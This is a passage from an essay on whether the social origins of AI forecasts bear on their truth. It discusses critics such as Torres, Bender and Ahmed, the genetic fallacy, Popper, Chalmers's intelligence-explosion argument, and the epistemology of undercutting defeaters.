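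Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, gives the concept some credit. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are responsible for deaths, because AI could save the sick and the starving. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be the first thing a medieval peasant noticed. Knowing these shared premises helps an outsider follow the disagreement.

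The same example shows that the premises do little to determine the forecast, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen have the same intellectual ancestors and make opposite forecasts about what AGI will do to us. Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of what AI executives say, similarly found that longtermism can motivate criticism of AI as a risk to human existence or be used to present AGI as necessary for humanity's future.

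Ideas can also become independent of their origins. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and researchers now use both to measure discrimination in AI systems. A statistical formula is probably easier to separate from its inventor's purposes than a vision of improved humanity is, as a defender of Gebru and Torres could argue, but a forecast of HLMI by 2042 is more like the formula.

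Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is "about factual matters", since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. Brennan's claim that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it" is too strong, because how much someone values future generations affects how seriously they take a one-in-a-thousand risk, though it doesn't change the probability.

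People outside the bundle have reached the same worry in other ways. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the passage. He wrote this decades before anyone called themselves an extropian, a rationalist or a longtermist. He is a weaker counterexample to Crawford's argument, since he was a white professor at a leading American university.

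### Money and attention

Bold forecasts can also bring in money. Sociologists studied this in other technologies long before the AI boom. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues described expectations as "generative" because they attract investment, recruit allies, give a project legitimacy and define people's roles in it. Harro van Lente, a co-author, had earlier shown how a promise becomes an obligation once enough people accept it. The usual example is Moore's law, which chip makers treated as a schedule they had to keep, and this helped to keep it true.

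Money influences forecasts in a more complicated way than the word "hype" implies. A company chief who predicts AGI by 2030 to raise money may get the money, spend it on computers and researchers, and so bring AGI closer. The commercial motive would then have made the forecast more accurate.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI is a case of what he calls deep hype. Investors usually find out fairly quickly whether an ordinary promise was hype, but the promises made for AGI concern the transformation of civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check them now, so enthusiasm can last long enough to keep investment coming. When a narrow technology such as a new form of insulin fails, everyone can see it, whereas the promoters of a technology that might do anything can respond to a disappointment by changing what they promise. He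 also argues that venture capitalists, who back unprofitable companies in the hope of enormous growth, have every reason to prefer a story of this kind.

His evidence consists of statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters, which he sorts by the kind of uncertainty they exploit. They support his account of how the promises work. But he also writes that AGI lacks "clear definition or technical feasibility". Promotional material cannot establish the claim about feasibility, and he relies on other people's technical papers for it. Deep hype also fits claims that can't be checked, such as "AI will transform civilisation", much better than claims like "AI will do most software work by 2028", which can be checked within two years.

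A related complaint is that company leaders make AGI sound inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays whose phrases match Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. One divides human history into named Ages, with AGI's as the next. The other presents AGI as speeding humanity towards where it "was already headed". On this reading, the essays present decisions by particular firms and investors as a historical process that "no one chose and no one can reasonably oppose". This is a little harsh on Altman, who also wrote that reaching the new age would take computing power, energy and human will.

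The complaint is mainly about responsibility, but it also exposes a weak point in some forecasts. Forecasters who extrapolate trends in computing power assume, often without saying so, that investors will keep paying for the computers. If AGI depends on investors' choices, a forecast should be conditional on them, since a financial crash or a new law could make it wrong.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna see self-interest in warnings about AI as well as in promises about it. In a passage of *The AI Con* quoted by Religion News Service, they grant that some people who sign statements about extinction are genuinely concerned. For others, they write, the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power", which brings investment to Musk's and Altman's companies, or funding to research centres such as the one Malo Bourgon runs. Adam Becker adds that even the sincere signatories help to sell the technology.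 Advertisers apparently also think fear can sell, since a recent Super Bowl commercial shows Amazon's assistant Alexa+ killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

Bender and Hanna show that some of the people giving warnings have something to gain, which is enough to support their advice to ignore predictions of both utopia and disaster. Self-interest explains forecasts of when AI will become highly capable better than it explains forecasts of danger. A company raising money benefits from saying that its product will soon be extraordinarily capable. It is much less clear that the company benefits from saying that the product may kill its customers, since regulators hear this too. Bourgon's institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, wants AI companies to stop. Its staff may still have an interest in alarming their donors, but that interest differs from Altman's.

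Some people have also given warnings against their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

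These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are sales talk, though a resignation is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Someone who leaves a company may still gain attention, a new job or the admiration of friends.

### A community that recruits and funds its own

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and their colleagues are interested in something closer to the admiration of friends. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they describe a student who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about the future of humanity. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Nobody deceives the student, but nearly everything the student has read about AI's future has come from the same circle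 of people.

Ahmed and her colleagues call this circle an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: building a membership through forums and career advice, forecasting, publishing research, and running prize competitions. They also traced some of its funding. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects.

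These activities could push forecasts in one direction, because the same community attracts believers, repeats its own estimates, and awards the grants and prizes. *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the summary of a podcast interview, describes a community that reproduces its own urgency, partly out of American fear that China will build AGI first. In their paper, Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims, which does not amount to calling the claims false.

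Money probably wasn't what held the community together, since the paper itself reports that the community was "still going strong" after FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund dissolved. The community also can't be the only source of concern about AI, because Wiener raised concerns before its forums existed. The hosts of Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* cite a report for the US State Department in which many people working in AI expressed worries about its safety. That might be independent support for the community's concerns, but Ahmed and her colleagues could reply that the community has spread through the industry, so some of those workers may be members.

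In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how closed the field is by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety here means work on robust, controllable systems and on existential risk, and ethics means work on fairness, accountability and present harms. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. That figure rose above 90% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, so a small number of people accounted for much of the collaboration between the two fields.

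Many of the critics belong to the ethics camp, whose researchers also collaborate mostly with each other. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. If working mainly with like-minded people is a reason to doubt safety researchers' forecasts, it is nearly as good a reason to doubt the critics' confidence that the forecasts are a distraction.

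The numbers need some caution because many papers in the safety category are technical work whose authors may have no view about extinction. Slightly more than half of the authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects. People can also read and learn from colleagues they have never written a paper with.

### What a uniform group fails to notice

The philosophers of science Helen Longino and Sandra Harding give the best reason to care about who works in a field even when everyone in it is honest and careful. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. Anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men had driven human evolution took ancient chipped stones for hunting tools. Others, who thought that gathering by women had been more important, took the same stones for tools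 for collecting and preparing plants. Studying the stones more carefully would not have settled the disagreement, because it came from what each side had assumed beforehand.

If all the anthropologists had started from the hunting story, nobody would have noticed that it was an assumption. Longino concluded that objectivity belongs more to communities than to individuals. A community is objective to the extent that it has recognised places for criticism, changes its beliefs in response, has public standards that critics can appeal to, and lets people speak with equal intellectual authority.

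Harding similarly argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that having a second team repeat an experiment can remove biases on which the two teams differ, but not biases they share. She called for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own assumptions as rigorously as they examine their subject. She recommended starting from the lives of people whom institutions exclude, because they have less reason to take those institutions' assumptions for granted.

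Cave's paper discusses a good candidate for a shared assumption, the claim that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote this in 2014, and some 8,000 people, including many well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter repeating it. Cave points out that for most of the past two thousand years people would have thought the claim plainly false. Writers in the 18th century credited hard work and thrift, and even Galton thought that achievement needed zeal and labour as well as ability. Modern intelligence tests do not measure creativity, leadership or charisma.

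If civilisation also depends on patience, trust and physical work, a machine that is superb at reasoning might transform it more slowly than the signatories expected. They might reply that by "intelligence" they meant whatever enables people to achieve their goals, including charisma. As Cave recognises, this defends their sentence by stretching the word to cover every human talent. But a machine that needed all those talents would be much harder to build. Either way, the forecasters would have learned something from an objection raised by a historian of ideas rather than a fellow engineer.

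Longino's argument therefore implies that a uniform group's agreement is weaker evidence for its forecast than the number of people agreeing would suggest. It is not a reason to reject the forecast. The remedy it offers is to let critics in and answer them. AI safety researchers have partly done this, since their forums are open and the objections of Gebru, Chiang and Bender are widely known. It is less clear whether they change their minds in response. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual ecosystem, the field escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

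Universities may not be a much better place for the criticism. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, criticism of the industry has to come from outside computer science, where forecasters can more easily ignore it.

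The kind of diversity a field lacks also matters. Harding's reasoning favours people from excluded social groups, and that seems right for questions about who AI will harm. But the date of HLMI may depend more on whether larger training runs keep producing better systems. The critic most likely to spot a mistake there could be a neuroscientist or a chip engineer of the same class, race and sex as the forecasters.

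The argument also doesn't tell us whether a forecast is too bold or too cautious. Critics of AI forecasts usually suppose that a narrow circle of enthusiasts will expect too much too soon, but a shared assumption can also make a group too cautious. Benjamin Todd thinks this happened to almost everyone who had been forecasting AI, including the enthusiasts.

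## The argument that a claim's origin does not show it to be false

If a group's shared assumptions can make it too cautious as easily as too bold, then tracing those assumptions to a class or a community won't show whether HLMI will arrive early, late or never. Defenders of AI forecasts argue more generally that anyone who treats the cause of a belief as settling whether it is true commits the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origins).

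### Why the inference fails

Erol's *Genetic Fallacy and Its Application to an Anti-Immigrant Argument*, published in an open textbook, describes the genetic fallacy as confusing an account of where something came from with a justification for it. Reference works usually credit the name to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who published *Logic and Scientific Method* in 1934, but the criticism is older. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* in The Nation and said it committed "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout. Adler thought Durant had replaced logic with psychology.

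Someone might commit this fallacy about AI by arguing that a researcher predicts HLMI by 2042 because she grew up in a church that expected the end times, and that HLMI will therefore not arrive by 2042. Even if her upbringing does explain her prediction, HLMI could still arrive by then.

August Kekulé, the German chemist who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, later said the idea came to him when he dozed off and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, not because of the dream, and in 1929 the crystallographer Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the ring is flat. Dreaming is a very poor way to work out the structure of molecules, but Kekulé was right about the ring.

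Showing that a belief has an unreliable cause also supports the opposite belief less than people tend to think. Suppose the researcher had tossed a coin to decide whether to predict HLMI by 2042. The result of the toss doesn't depend on when HLMI will arrive, so her prediction is no evidence either way, and someone who put the chance at 30% before hearing it should still put it at 30%. To argue from its cause that the forecast is false, a critic would need to show that the cause makes people wrong more often than chance would, and few critics of AI researchers have tried to do so.

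The mistake can also lead people to accept a forecast because of who made it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has warned that AI could be catastrophic. His standing is a good reason to listen to him, but it does not prove that his warning is true.

### Attacks on people and attacks on arguments

An ad hominem argument attacks the person making a claim. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni criticised fears of superintelligence, he quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he later apologised for it as an ad hominem attack. An argument can commit the genetic fallacy without insulting anyone. A textbook example is the argument that nobody should wear a wedding ring because rings once stood for the chains that kept wives from running away. David Noble's history of technology as a religious project was also about a tradition, and an engineer could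 read it without taking offence.

The genetic fallacy and the ad hominem fallacy overlap when the alleged origin of a claim is somebody's motive. An example is the argument that a council can ignore objections to a bus timetable because only property developers object to it, even though developers may know a lot about buses. But attacking a person isn't always a mistake. A lawyer may fairly tell a jury not to rely on the testimony of a witness who has been convicted of lying, and goes wrong only by concluding that the witness must be lying now.

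A bad argument for a claim also does not show that the claim is false. *The Singularity* (2010), a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, discusses an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 1996. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines as able as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite.

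Chalmers pointed out that physics doesn't allow this, and that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing both his argument from hardware trends and his prediction of a singularity by 2021. But these points don't show that machines will never far surpass people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that they would, without assuming anything about doubling times. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can.

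### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, thought people were pointing to the origins of beliefs to avoid arguing about them. In a 1941 essay he named the habit Bulverism, after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. Five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that instead of refuting opponents, he can assume they are wrong and explain how the error came about.

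Lewis asked his readers to imagine that he had done his accounts and believed he had a large bank balance. They would have to check his arithmetic, not study his psychology, to find out whether this was wishful thinking. If the arithmetic was wrong, his wish to be rich might then help to explain the mistake.

Bulverism is harder to spot than the plain genetic fallacy because the Bulverist never states the inference. A writer who spends ten pages on why company chiefs want to believe in AGI may never say that AGI isn't coming. Readers infer this because people rarely explain at such length why someone believes something true. Enthusiasts do the same when they attribute a sceptic's doubts to fear of losing a job or an inability to imagine change.

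Lewis advised showing that a belief is false before explaining why someone holds it. David Bloor would reject this advice, because his rule of symmetry lets a sociologist explain a belief without first determining whether it is true. But neither man thinks that explaining a belief shows it to be false.

### Popper's objection to the sociology of knowledge

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued against Karl Mannheim that scientists have to check claims as a group. He didn't claim that scientists are free of prejudice. In a passage reproduced in Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he wrote that objectivity comes from "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and cannot come from each of them trying to be objective.

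Popper thought this co-operation had two parts. The first is free criticism. A scientist may be sure that a theory is beyond attack, but rivals take this as a challenge. The second is a way of settling disputes that all of them accept. In the natural sciences this is public experience, meaning observations and experiments that anybody who takes the trouble can repeat. Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and getting results that matched those of scientists elsewhere. He denied that this would be science, because nobody else was there to correct Crusoe's prejudices.

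If Popper is right, AI researchers' partiality is something they share with researchers in successful sciences. It matters more whether rivals can attack the forecasts and whether anything can decide between them. Rivals can and do attack forecasts of HLMI, but there is mostly no way to decide between those forecasts, so Popper's defence works much better for chemistry than for a forecast for 2042. It also doesn't help where, as Helen Longino warned, the rivals all share an assumption.

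Popper did not always follow his own advice. He wrote that Hegel's philosophy was inspired by an interest in restoring the Prussian government of Frederick William III, and that it "cannot therefore be taken seriously" (reproduced in Cranswick, *Extracts from "The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2"*). Popper had other objections to Hegel, but this one is a clear example of the genetic fallacy, because it gives no reason to think that anything Hegel wrote was mistaken.

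Popper did much better with Marx. He called the religious element in Marxism "unmistakable", much as Robert Geraci later did with robotics, but he also addressed Marx's prediction that the workers' misery would grow as capital accumulated. Popper answered that capital had accumulated while child labour and working hours had declined. That answer would be just as good if Marxism had no religious element.

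### Yudkowsky's rules

Yudkowsky began his blog post *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) by asking how judging a claim by its origin could be a fallacy at all. People trust a chess move recommended by Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because they understand the program that produced it, even though they couldn't work through all the possible games themselves. It is hard to see what makes a belief reliable if not the process that produces it.

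He answered that the original cause of a belief is only part of what now supports or undermines it. Chemists have so much evidence for the benzene ring that, as he put it, it would make no difference if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. The fallacy is treating a belief's origin as if it settled the matter when other justifications exist.

He wasn't writing about forecasts, but two of his rules of thumb apply to the dispute over AI. The first is that people should be suspicious of accusations about the origins of beliefs they dislike, especially when the believers offer reasons beyond their own authority. The classic example of a bad accusation is "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars". The second is that nobody should expect to learn much about a technical question by psychoanalysing the people involved, because technical arguments, where they exist,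 "get priority".

Yudkowsky warns about AI for a living and is often psychoanalysed, so he benefits from these rules. By the rules themselves, that does not count against them. He also advised people to be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they have since rejected, and that rule is less convenient for him. In 1996 he expected a singularity because computers were getting faster. He later gave up that argument but still believed that machines could rapidly surpass people. He can cite Good's argument as separate support, but his own rule still gives him a reason to check that he isn't holding on to an old conclusion and finding new reasons for it.

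### Chalmers puts the argument into premises

Chalmers set out to assess the idea of an intelligence explosion regardless of where it had been discussed. Good was an eminent academic, but Chalmers noted that most of the discussion since had been on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. Academics had largely ignored the idea, perhaps because it sounded so speculative.

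Chalmers rewrote it as an argument with three premises. The first is that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries. The second is that if it does, AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades. The third is that if that happens, AI vastly more intelligent than any person will follow within further decades. Each premise includes the condition that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate decision, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and Chalmers wanted opponents to say which.

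Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would be AI. Philosophers have attacked each step. John Searle, for example, held that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers replied that "intelligence" in this argument could mean intelligent behaviour, since a system that acted with superhuman skill would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

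A journal then published 26 commentaries, and Chalmers (2012) replied to them. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics, of whom only three had engaged with his arguments in detail. One was the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected that improvements can continue forever but never pass a certain limit. If the first generation of machines gained 10 points and each later one gained a tenth as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 12. Chalmers replied that his definitions required each step to be larger than some fixed minimum, which rules out such a series. He allowed that McDermott could still question whether steps of that size would continue.

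This seems to be the right thing to disagree about, and the two men reached it without discussing each other's backgrounds, though they had material for that. Chalmers recalled that he first thought about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in an AI laboratory in the early 1990s. It felt like his own idea, but he had already come across Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and thought he had probably picked it up from others. He found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. Critics of the AI community could cite this as a frank account of how its ideas spread, but it has no bearing on whether improvements shrink.

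One commentator, Eric Steinhart, had connected the singularity with theology, and another, Damien Broderick, with science fiction. Chalmers found the connections fascinating but observed that very few of the older works contain machines that design better machines, which then design even better ones. This partly answers Geraci, because the apocalyptic texts describe a transformed world, but the idea that such machines would bring it about came from elsewhere.

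### Critics have backgrounds too

People on both sides of the debate over AI's dangers have something to gain. Mark Zuckerberg, who has dismissed fears about AI, runs a company that regulators could hurt. Malo Bourgon, who raises such fears, runs an institute that depends on donors who share them. If a claim were false whenever the person making it had an interest in it, Zuckerberg would be wrong to deny that AI is a grave danger, and Bourgon would be wrong to assert it. They can't both be wrong, because one claim is the denial of the other, so a person's interest in a claim does not show that it is false.

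Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined the sceptics' side of the debate in a 2018 paper. He defined politicised scepticism as doubt that people express in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject. He based the idea on the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s tried to make the link between smoking and cancer look unresolved so that governments wouldn't regulate cigarettes. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming.

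Baum thought this might happen with superintelligence. Large companies could build it and would have reasons to resist regulation. Regulation would also restrict the computer scientists who know most about the technology, whereas with tobacco, the experts on cancer were not the agronomists who grew the crop. Some university researchers might instead play down superintelligence to protect the field's reputation, because AI research had lost funding in the 1970s after failing to deliver on its early promises.

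He found hints of all this but nothing on the scale of tobacco. Most of the scepticism seemed honest to him, and an earlier survey had found that only two of 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence dismissed concerns about its risks. He also noticed that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible, as polluters do when they advertise their concern for the environment. So a company's interests don't predict which side it will take, which makes them a poor guide to which side is right.

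Baum had a position too. GCRI announced the paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), which presents it alongside the institute's other work on the risk of artificial superintelligence. An organisation devoted to global catastrophes has an interest in people taking them seriously. Baum avoided the fallacy by saying he took no side on whether the sceptics were correct, and he allowed that they might be.

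Critics of AI forecasts also have interests that could bias them. Geraci studies religion, a subject that looks more important if robotics is full of theology. Adam Becker, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna had books to sell, and Timnit Gebru has to raise money for a research institute, as Bourgon does. If forecasters' backgrounds refuted their forecasts, the critics' backgrounds would refute their criticisms too.

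The symmetry doesn't show that everyone is equally biased. In 1955, a cancer researcher and a cigarette company's chemist both had careers to think about, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that their interests cancelled out. Becker's royalties are also much smaller than the sums at stake in an AI company's fundraising round. A critic can fairly point this out, but the dispute is then about how much each side's interests distort its judgement, and nobody is claiming to have refuted the other side's view.

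### How the critics answer

Popper thought Mannheim's theory was protected from criticism, since a sociologist could explain away any objection by pointing to the objector's social position. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann later compared using the sociology of knowledge to establish its own validity to trying to push a bus while riding in it.

Bloor accepted that his strong programme applies to itself. Under a rule he called reflexivity, sociologists must be able to explain their own theories in the same way as everyone else's. Since he never held that a social cause makes a belief false, he can agree that his theory has a history in 1970s Edinburgh and still believe it. *A Sociological Theory of Objectivity* argues that objectivity itself is social, which puts Bloor closer to Popper than one might expect. For Popper, though, the group matters because its members criticise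 one another, while Bloor thinks a belief gets its impersonal, stable character from being a social institution.

Mannheim's defenders make a similar reply. Reynolds (2021), in *The Sociologist of Knowledge in the Positivism Dispute*, points out that Mannheim asked intellectuals to criticise their own social position as part of criticising society, and that Popper took little interest in this. Morrow, in *Conjectures without refutations*, concludes that Popper badly misunderstood Mannheim and that their views are more compatible than Popper thought. If Reynolds and Morrow are right, Popper's objection applies to a cruder theory than Mannheim's, though some people certainly hold that cruder theory.

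Many critics of AI forecasts can also reply that they never claimed to refute them. Geraci wrote mostly about the forecasts' influence, and Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues did not call the AI safety community's claims false, so it is unfair to accuse them of the genetic fallacy. The accusation fits Thelot better, since he took the forecasts' resemblance to old prophecies as a reason not to worry much.

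In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan writes that the story of a coming superintelligence has "very little to do with any scientific consensus" and emerged from "particular corridors of power". Read strictly, this is a claim about the story's support and history. It doesn't imply that superintelligence won't come, though many readers will think it does. The history is also doubtful. On Chalmers's account, the idea spent decades on internet forums and in popular books, far from any corridor of power, while most academics ignored it. A critic who relies on a belief's origins has to get them right, which can be as hard as checking the belief itself.

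### Forecasts that come without reasons

A forecaster's background doesn't show that a forecast is false, but it can still be relevant to how far the forecast should be trusted. Defenders of AI forecasts sometimes write as if the genetic fallacy made background irrelevant altogether. Lewis could tell critics who doubted his bank balance to do the sum themselves because the figures were available. A researcher who answers "2042" in a survey gives a conclusion without the reasoning needed to check it.

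Yudkowsky conceded in the same post that where the evidence isn't clear-cut, people do need to consider where an idea came from. They need to give experts more credence than others if their field has earned respect, and to distrust people with untrustworthy motives who can offer no arguments apart from their own authority. His friend Hal Finney suggested calling this legitimate use of an idea's origin the "genetic heuristic". For example, someone who can't search the game tree has to judge Deep Blue's moves by how good the program is. Evidence of a fault in the program would be an undercutting reason, one that weakens the support for a move without showing that the move is bad.

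Readers can test the three premises in Chalmers's paper without knowing anything about him, but those premises support only the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive within centuries. He also wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He gave some reasons for caution, mainly that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, but no calculation that produces the figure. To decide whether to rely on it, readers have to ask how good Chalmers is at judgements of this kind and whether anything besides the evidence influenced him.

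## The argument that a claim's origin can still lower confidence in it

A reader who accepts Chalmers's figure for the chance of human-level AI before 2100 is trusting his judgement. If the reader then learns that something other than evidence swayed Chalmers, it seems sensible to trust the figure less, even though human-level AI has not become less likely. Philosophers disagree about when this reaction is right.

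### Rebutting and undercutting reasons

The philosopher John Pollock observed in *Defeasible Reasoning* that much good reasoning is open to revision. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, may reasonably conclude that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan, they must give up that conclusion, even though their earlier observations were correct.

The black swan is a rebutting reason because it shows that the conclusion, that all swans are white, is false. Rebutting reasons can also be weaker. Pollock imagines an ornithologist, Herbert, who says that not all swans are white. Herbert could be mistaken, but his word is still some reason to think the conclusion false.

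Suppose that Simon, whom the listener knows to be reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. The listener should stop relying on Herbert but hasn't learned anything about swans. As Pollock says, Herbert "might have accidentally gotten it right". Simon's remark is an undercutting reason, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence (Herbert said so) supports the conclusion (it is true).

After hearing Simon, the listener should go back to whatever they thought before Herbert spoke. In Pollock's example they had already concluded from experience that all swans were white, so they should believe that again. Someone who had never thought about swans should go back to having no opinion.

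A critic who says that a company's CEO predicts AGI by 2030 because the company needs investors is doing what Simon did. If the critic is right, people who relied on the CEO's prediction should return to the view they held before hearing it, which for some may have been that AGI by 2030 was quite likely. By contrast, showing that the world could not generate enough electricity for the necessary training runs would give everyone a reason to think the prediction false.

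Scott Sturgeon objected that an undercutting reason affects only people who have a view about what their own belief is based on. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo 2018) defends Pollock's account against him. Sturgeon's point matters in practice, whoever is right about the theory. Simon's remark makes no difference to someone who saw the black swan herself. Many readers could not say whether they expect powerful AI because they have followed the evidence or because clever people seem to expect it. Until they know, they can't tell how much criticism of those people should change their minds.

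### Cohen's worry about Oxford

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the distinction between analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on how the world is. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept this distinction and Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, which is "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

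Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, explains why this is hard to resolve. If it is irrational to keep any belief that has an irrelevant cause, people must give up nearly all their beliefs, because upbringing and schooling influenced them. But if irrelevant causes never matter, someone who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine can rationally keep believing it. Cohen himself suggested setting aside such "morose meanderings".

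The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good evidence for a belief need not worry about where the belief came from. If their upbringing inclined them towards what the evidence supports, they could "count it as a piece of luck". Vavova answers that this would let people ignore even the strongest evidence that they had made a mistake, as long as that evidence was about them and not the subject.

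The cause of a belief may also be a good reason for it, so the accusation "you just believe that because" does not necessarily undermine the belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen, a memory that both explains and supports the belief.

White thought that when the accusation does have force, that force comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard disagreed with him, regardless of how he reached his own opinion. White granted that in a case where Harvard had no graduate students, Cohen should still worry if he had good reason to think such students would have rejected the distinction. But he saw this as a worry about disagreement too.

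Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. A citizen who learned that a dictator had brainwashed everyone would have good reason to doubt his own beliefs, although no one disputed them. Likewise, if a community of AI forecasters shares a bias, as critics allege, its members' agreement with one another does not remove the reason to doubt their forecasts.

### Does the cause matter unless it shows unreliability?

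Vavova's own answer starts from an imagined experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data overwhelmingly favourable and buys her grandmother a puppy. Later she gets an email saying that half the volunteers saw a version of the video with hidden cues that made them read the data as favourable, and that the experimenters can't tell her which half she was in.

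The volunteer would be wrong to argue that pet therapy obviously works and so she must have been in the lucky half, because the email gives her reason to doubt her confidence in the data. The experimenter, like anybody, might also have fallen for hidden cues at some point, but has no particular reason to think so, whereas the volunteer has learned that there is a 50% chance that it happened to her.

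Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Suppose Cohen had known that Harvard's teachers won students over with charisma, while Oxford's were dull. He could then have trusted his Oxford opinion a little more without first assuming it was correct. In fact he thought the two universities equally good, so he had no such reason to favor his Oxford opinion and should have become less confident in it.

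The same reasoning applies to the machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey. A respondent with a North American degree who expected HLMI in 74 years can't dismiss the 30-year answer by saying that he was lucky to study where people see the matter clearly. He needs a reason to think so that doesn't assume 74 years is about right. If he has none, he should be less sure of his figure. It is harder to say whether he should raise or lower it. Vavova accepts that people sometimes can't correct for an influence because they don't know what it did.

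Vavova's principle puts the burden of proof on the doubter. White worried about a stricter rule, under which people must lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. Vavova rejects this rule too. Nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once, because they would have nothing left to check them against. But someone deciding whether to believe a stranger's forecast doesn't face this problem. It seems reasonable for them to ask for evidence that the stranger is good at forecasting, and they can keep the rest of their beliefs while doing so.

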